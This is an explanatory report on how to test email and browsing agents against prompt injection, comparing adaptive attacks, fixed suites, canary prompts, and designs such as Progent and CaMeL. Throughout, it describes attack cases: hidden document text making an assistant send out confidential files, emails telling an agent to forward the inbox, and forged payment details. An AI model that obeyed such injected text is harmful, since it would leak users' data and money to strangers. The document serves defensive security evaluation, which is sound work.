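Outsiders often can't repeat the tests. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, but this means nobody else can check the 0.05% figure in the same way. Because Anthropic switched to a stronger attacker, its new results can't be compared with its old ones. It therefore reported results from both attackers for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and plans to use only the stronger one from now on.

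Critics can also say that testers give the attacker too much information. A real attacker doesn't usually know what the employee will ask the email assistant to do, or see how it responds to each failed attack. Some evidence supports this objection. Hofer and colleagues took injections that GCG had optimized on Qwen3-4B and tested them unchanged on other models. The injections succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within the Qwen family, they still worked 22% to 36% of the time. An attacker who practices on a free model may therefore have little success unless the target is closely related to it.

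But TAP's reusable text, written without knowledge of the user's exact request, did as well on average as the tailored injections. The text that TAP developed on GPT-5 for banking, office and Slack tasks never worked on GPT-5 in travel tasks, though. If the target assistant is on sale, an outsider can also practice on it rather than on a distantly related model. The vending machine attack needed only a description and a good simulation.

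### Crude attacks and rising stakes

A different objection is that most real attackers may not bother to adapt. When *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described indirect prompt injection in real applications, evidence of injections outside the laboratory was still anecdotal. For example, some people had put instructions for Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, on their personal web pages. The researchers tested their own attacks on made-up applications and on local web pages that Bing Chat read, and the attacks often worked on the first try, even with spelling mistakes. If attackers still mostly copy simple instructions from one another, a fixed suite may resemble the attacks the email assistant receives on an ordinary day more closely than a search with hundreds of attempts does.

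Surveys of public web pages can help test this idea, but they find only the injections that their search methods recognize. They will tend to catch blunt commands and miss false payment details that look like an ordinary bill. They also can't count an email that one attacker wrote for one company. A count of attacks doesn't measure harm either, because one injection that works may do more damage than a thousand crude ones that every current model ignores.

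Attackers also have more reason to try as agents become more useful. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that its browser agent becomes a higher-value target as it helps people get more done. New products also quickly attract skilled researchers, and thieves could do the same work. VentureBeat reports that, days after Anthropic launched its Cowork assistant, researchers at PromptArmor found that a hidden injection in a document could make Cowork send out a user's confidential files.

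An attacker can also spread the effort of developing a good attack over many victims. As Anthropic points out, a single injection on a public web page or in a shared document could compromise any agent that reads it.

For these reasons, the cost of a successful attack can be more useful to a company than a verdict of safe or unsafe. *SecPO* found that its training raised the average cost of a successful adaptive attack from $5.92 to $34.90, and the average number of queries from 109 to 227. These averages leave out spending on attacks that never worked, so an attacker would pay more than this for each success. Someone playing a prank on the email assistant might not spend $35, but someone who could use it to redirect a supplier's payment probably would.

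## What are canned tests good for, and what must stand beside them?

The security team can't hire attackers every time somebody changes a setting, so most of its tests will always be canned. Relying on canned tests does no harm if the team draws only the conclusions each test supports.

| Claim | Test | When to run it | When the result stops counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defense is switched on | Smoke test, canary prompt | After every deployment, and at intervals in production | At the next deployment, or when a scheduled test fails to run |
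| The defense has not got worse | Fixed suite | Before each release | At the review date, or once the filter has trained on the cases |
| The defense will stop an attacker | Adaptive attacks by programs and people | Before launch, and after a material change to the model, tools or defense | After the next such change, or when much stronger attackers appear |
| A designed limit is in place | Canned tests of the rule | After every change to the code | When somebody adds a route around the rule |

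### How often to run canary prompts

The interval between canary prompts determines how long a failure can go unnoticed. If the assistant reads 2,000 outside emails a day and the filter fails completely, sending a canary prompt every 15 minutes will reveal the failure after about seven minutes on average, when about ten emails have gone through unchecked. With a daily prompt, the average would be about 1,000 emails.

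The team needs at least one canary email for each route by which outside text reaches the model, and one that sits close to the filter's threshold. It also needs to decide in advance what happens when a test fails, including who has the authority, at any hour, to stop the assistant from reading outside mail. Otherwise a test may detect a problem that nobody on duty can stop.

### How to maintain a fixed suite

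A fixed suite is useful for comparing one release with the next, provided the engineers haven't trained the filter on it. The team can guard against this by keeping some of the cases private. Suppose it has 400 emails and shares half with the engineers. Before an update, the filter misses 20 emails in each half. Afterwards, it misses none of the shared emails and 18 of the private ones. The private emails show that the filter has mostly learned the shared examples, although engineers who saw only their half would think they had solved the problem.

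This works only if rewordings of the same attack stay in the same half. Private cases also become less private with use, because a supplier that hosts the filter receives every email the team sends it and may train on those emails. The team should occasionally move old private cases into the shared half and write new ones to replace them.

After an incident, the team should add the attack to the test suite. If the attack was an email and the team stores only that email, engineers can pass the test by blocking that one message. The team should also store several rewordings, a version with a different goal, and a harmless email that looks similar. The harmless email tests whether the defense blocks legitimate messages too, since the quickest way to stop fake invoices is to block all invoices.

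Attacks go out of date at such different rates that any review date is somewhat arbitrary. Six months is a reasonable default, mainly because having a date makes someone check the suite. If nobody has reviewed the suite by then, the dashboard should show it as expired instead of green.

### When to bring in attackers

The team should run adaptive tests before launch and after any material change. It should write down in advance what counts as material, because a team with a late release has a reason to call a change minor. The list should include a new model, a retrained filter, a new source of outside text, and any new tool that can send or alter something. For example, if the assistant can now create calendar invitations, a stranger could get it to send out the budget figures in one. None of the 400 stored emails would reveal this, because they predate the tool.

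After smaller changes, such as a reworded system prompt, the team can run the fixed suite and call in attackers if the score moves more than expected. The team can then add the attacks that worked to the suite.

### When canned tests carry more weight

Canned tests can prove much more when security depends on a limit written in ordinary code. Suppose the company decides that the assistant can't send mail to an address outside an approved list unless the employee clicks to confirm. The code that enforces this compares the recipient with the list and never reads the email that persuaded the model to send something. If 500 differently worded injections all produced the same message to the same stranger, the code would make the same comparison each time, and the team would learn almost nothing more about the rule from the last 499.

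The tester should vary the outgoing message instead. A message to an approved address should go through, and one to an unapproved address should wait for a click. The tester can then put the unapproved address in the blind-copy field, hide it among ten approved ones, or make it differ from an approved address by a single letter. Other cases can check that confirming one message doesn't also confirm the next, and that the same rule applies to calendar invitations and shared documents. A few dozen cases could cover most of what the code does. A script can pass them directly to the code, so the model's refusals can't hide a fault.

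*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* applies a standard from a 1972 US Air Force study to limits of this kind. The mechanism that enforces them must check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. Canned tests help with the first requirement, but only for routes the testers know about.

Canned tests also can't show that the company chose the right rule. If the rule allows budget figures to be sent to approved suppliers, an attacker who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can receive them there without violating it.

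### An output filter that leaked nothing

A very simple limit did well in an April 2026 experiment. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, in a model's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them. The attacking model could draw on more than 40 strategies and sent ten messages per round, building on the five best from the round before. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

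The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1, with each secret worth 0.3. They attacked each defense until a leak scored at least 0.9 or 500 rounds had passed. Screening the input for suspicious messages failed in round 39, and an instruction never to reveal credentials failed in round 49. The sandwich defense, which put the security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, lasted until round 277. Its worst leak in a 25-round test had scored only 0.05. Scores typically stayed close to zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so early scores were of little use for predicting failure.

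The output filter was a piece of application code that compared each reply with the system prompt and blocked any reply that repeated part of it. It leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. A combination of all the defenses, including the filter, also leaked nothing. (The paper gives 15,000 attacks as the total for both setups, but six runs of that size would make 30,000.)

The task was very narrow, however. The filter had to recognize three known secrets and a fixed set of instructions, and each attack was a single message. More importantly, the scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact text from the system prompt, so the filter blocked the same leaks that the program could count. If the model had spelled the token backwards, the reply would have passed the filter and scored zero. The attacking model learned from those scores, which did not reward such tricks. Deep and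 colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring would miss reworded or encoded leaks. The result shows that the text comparison worked, which a few canned tests could also have shown.

Their conclusion that every defense relying on the model eventually broke also needs a qualification. When they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1, too low to include even one secret. That was a single run, and the result might not last. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI testing, and the paper recommends its products.

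This kind of filter wouldn't help the email assistant much, because budget figures change every month and the assistant often has good reason to mention them. The study also doesn't report how many ordinary replies the filter blocked, so the company can't tell from it how much the filter would interfere with normal use.

### How Progent limits tool calls

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits what an agent does rather than what it says. The paper's example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

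1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, which is a list of permitted tool calls. At this point, it permits only a search for Alice's email.
2. The agent finds the email. The list asks it to summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary on Slack, so the language model proposes rules that would permit this.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. The new one permits more, so it needs approval.
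4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, "alice", and the language model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name. This takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
5. The agent reads the recent mail, which includes an injection telling it to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but no rule permits the call. Progent blocks it and returns an error, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

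If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P permits, Progent applies a new policy P′ without approval only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The injection might also fool the language model that writes the policy. The solver would then detect that the new policy permitted more calls, and the approver could reject it. No wording can get around the solver's check, because the solver compares rules and doesn't interpret the email.

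This guarantee assumes that the user is honest, the first policy is sensible, and the approver rejects harmful changes. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as text that tricks the agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. If Progent is installed as a proxy between the agent and its tools, it doesn't cover tools built into the agent. A tester who tried only the external tools would miss that gap.

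On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate (ASR) for a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every new permission in this test, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% depends on how rarely the language model proposed a harmful rule, since nobody could reject one. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the ASR was zero, and only 6% of the policy updates needed approval.

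*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports a small independent test with a much weaker agent, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers wrote an attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorized step, hoping that the policy-writing model would permit it. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% under AgentDojo's stock attack, and the rate with Progent was 2.6% under the new attack. The new attack's milder wording may simply have been less persuasive to the agent. The researchers tried only one handwritten template and did not revise it, so a stronger attacker might do better. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

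In that test, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45% to 27%, and it multiplied the number of model calls per task by about 15.

### How CaMeL tracks data

A list of permitted calls doesn't help much if the user has asked the agent to send an email and the attacker only needs to change the address. CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from.

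In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL's planning model, which sees only this request, writes a short program that fetches the email, uses a second model with no tools to extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder there. An interpreter then runs the program.

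If the email contains an order to forward the inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards anything. But the injection could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL's developers pointed out this weakness in a similar two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023.

The remedy described in *CaMeLoT* (2026) is to label each value with its sources and who may read it. The address came from an outside email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too. The policy for the sending tool allows only trusted recipients, so if the address isn't already on the user's trusted list, the interpreter stops and asks for approval.

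A tester can check much of this with canned cases. For example, they could supply an untrusted address, copy it into a second variable, join it to other text, and confirm that the label survives each time. Some leaks are harder to find this way. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes how CaMeL can miss information that escapes through a branch of the program that doesn't run. If a program sends a message only when a secret number is even, the absence of a message reveals that the number is odd, even though the program sent no labeled data. One such leak reveals very little, but a test that checks only what the program sends won't detect it.

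### What CaMeL costs

Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and a mistake in them could undo the protection. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the design also struggles when the steps of a task come from outside text. With Alice's to-do list, for example, the planning model would have to write the program before anyone had read the list.

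Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces utility vary widely. CaMeL's developers reported that an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, while using about 2.8 times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks rarely or never got past CaMeL, found that it reduced clean utility by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. They didn't run it on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies. AgentDyn's developers did run it and recorded zero for both ASR and utility.

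A design's guarantees may also weaken when developers move it to a new setting. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model has to write a program that anticipates everything the screen might show, including cookie notices. An attacker can't add steps to this program, but can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicks it. CaMeL's policies are little help because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. Even without these policies, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

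Progent and CaMeL also ask a person to approve doubtful actions. A canned test can confirm that the request for approval appears, but not that anyone reads it. CaMeL's developers worry that users who see too many requests will approve everything. The company would have to test whether its own staff review requests carefully, for example by sending them practice requests they should refuse.

### What Singapore's guidance asks for

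IMDA's guidance is voluntary and deals mainly with tests before launch. IMDA wrote it to fit with other frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It accepts that a well-designed fixed benchmark may be enough for foreseeable risks. If rare failures would be serious, it recommends adding red teaming, since a benchmark can't include jailbreaks that nobody has discovered.

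The red teaming can be adaptive. In one of IMDA's examples, the testing firm Prism Eval attacked Changi Airport's customer chatbot with a tool that revised its prompts based on the chatbot's replies. IMDA also tells developers to repeat the relevant tests after making improvements or adding safeguards, and it calls monitoring after launch essential.

A company that followed this advice could still run too few tests. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If 30 independent trials produce no successful attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, or 1.5% if there are none in 200. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 IMDA gives. With 10,000, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only 63%.

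Another of IMDA's examples could mislead the company that owns the email assistant. IMDA suggests that adversarial prompts may be less of a concern for a medical chatbot because only staff use it. Only staff use the email assistant too, but anyone can send it text, so the company should ask who can write to the assistant as well as who can use it. IMDA's list of risk factors does include connections to other systems, which would help the company spot this risk.

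### Two assurance statements

The salesperson still has to tell the customer whether the company protects its assistant against prompt injection. One possible answer is short:

> The assistant passed 500 prompt injection attacks.

This could be true of an assistant whose filter was off, if the model resisted the attacks on its own. It could also be true if the filter had been trained on all 500 attacks, or if the attacks were rewordings of a single trick from 2023. The customer can't tell whether any of these is the case, or whether the company tested the version it is selling.

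A better answer, with invented figures, might look like this:

> The company tested version 4.2 of the assistant from November 2 to 13, 2026, with the same model, filter and settings that customers receive. The security team replayed 500 injection emails. It took 300 from public benchmarks and wrote 200 itself, which it has not shared with the filter's developers. The assistant carried out the attacker's goal in none of the 500 cases with the filter on and in 140 with it off. An outside firm then attacked a copy of the assistant for ten working days. The firm knew how the defenses worked, could see the assistant's replies and the filter's scores, and had up to 200 attempts at each of 20 goals. It achieved three, each time by getting the assistant to put a stranger's false payment details in a summary without a warning. The firm did not get the assistant to send mail to an unapproved address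 without a click. The assistant completed 81% of 300 ordinary tasks with its defenses on and 86% with them off. The company did not test attacks in languages other than English, attacks hidden in images, attacks from an approved contact's mailbox, or whether employees notice suspicious approval requests. This statement expires on May 13, 2027, or as soon as the company or a supplier changes the model, the tools or the defenses.

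From this, the customer can see that its accounts department should check payment details by telephone, whatever the assistant's summary contains. If it does business in Chinese, it should ask for more tests before buying. It can also see that the main result is imprecise, since three successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%, even for similar goals and an equally capable attacker.

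A supplier that gives the longer statement may still lose the sale, because it admits to three successful attacks while a competitor with a weaker product can truthfully advertise 500 passes and no failures. Customers can correct for this by asking every supplier for the same details and treating a missing answer about adaptive attacks as a sign that nobody has tried them.
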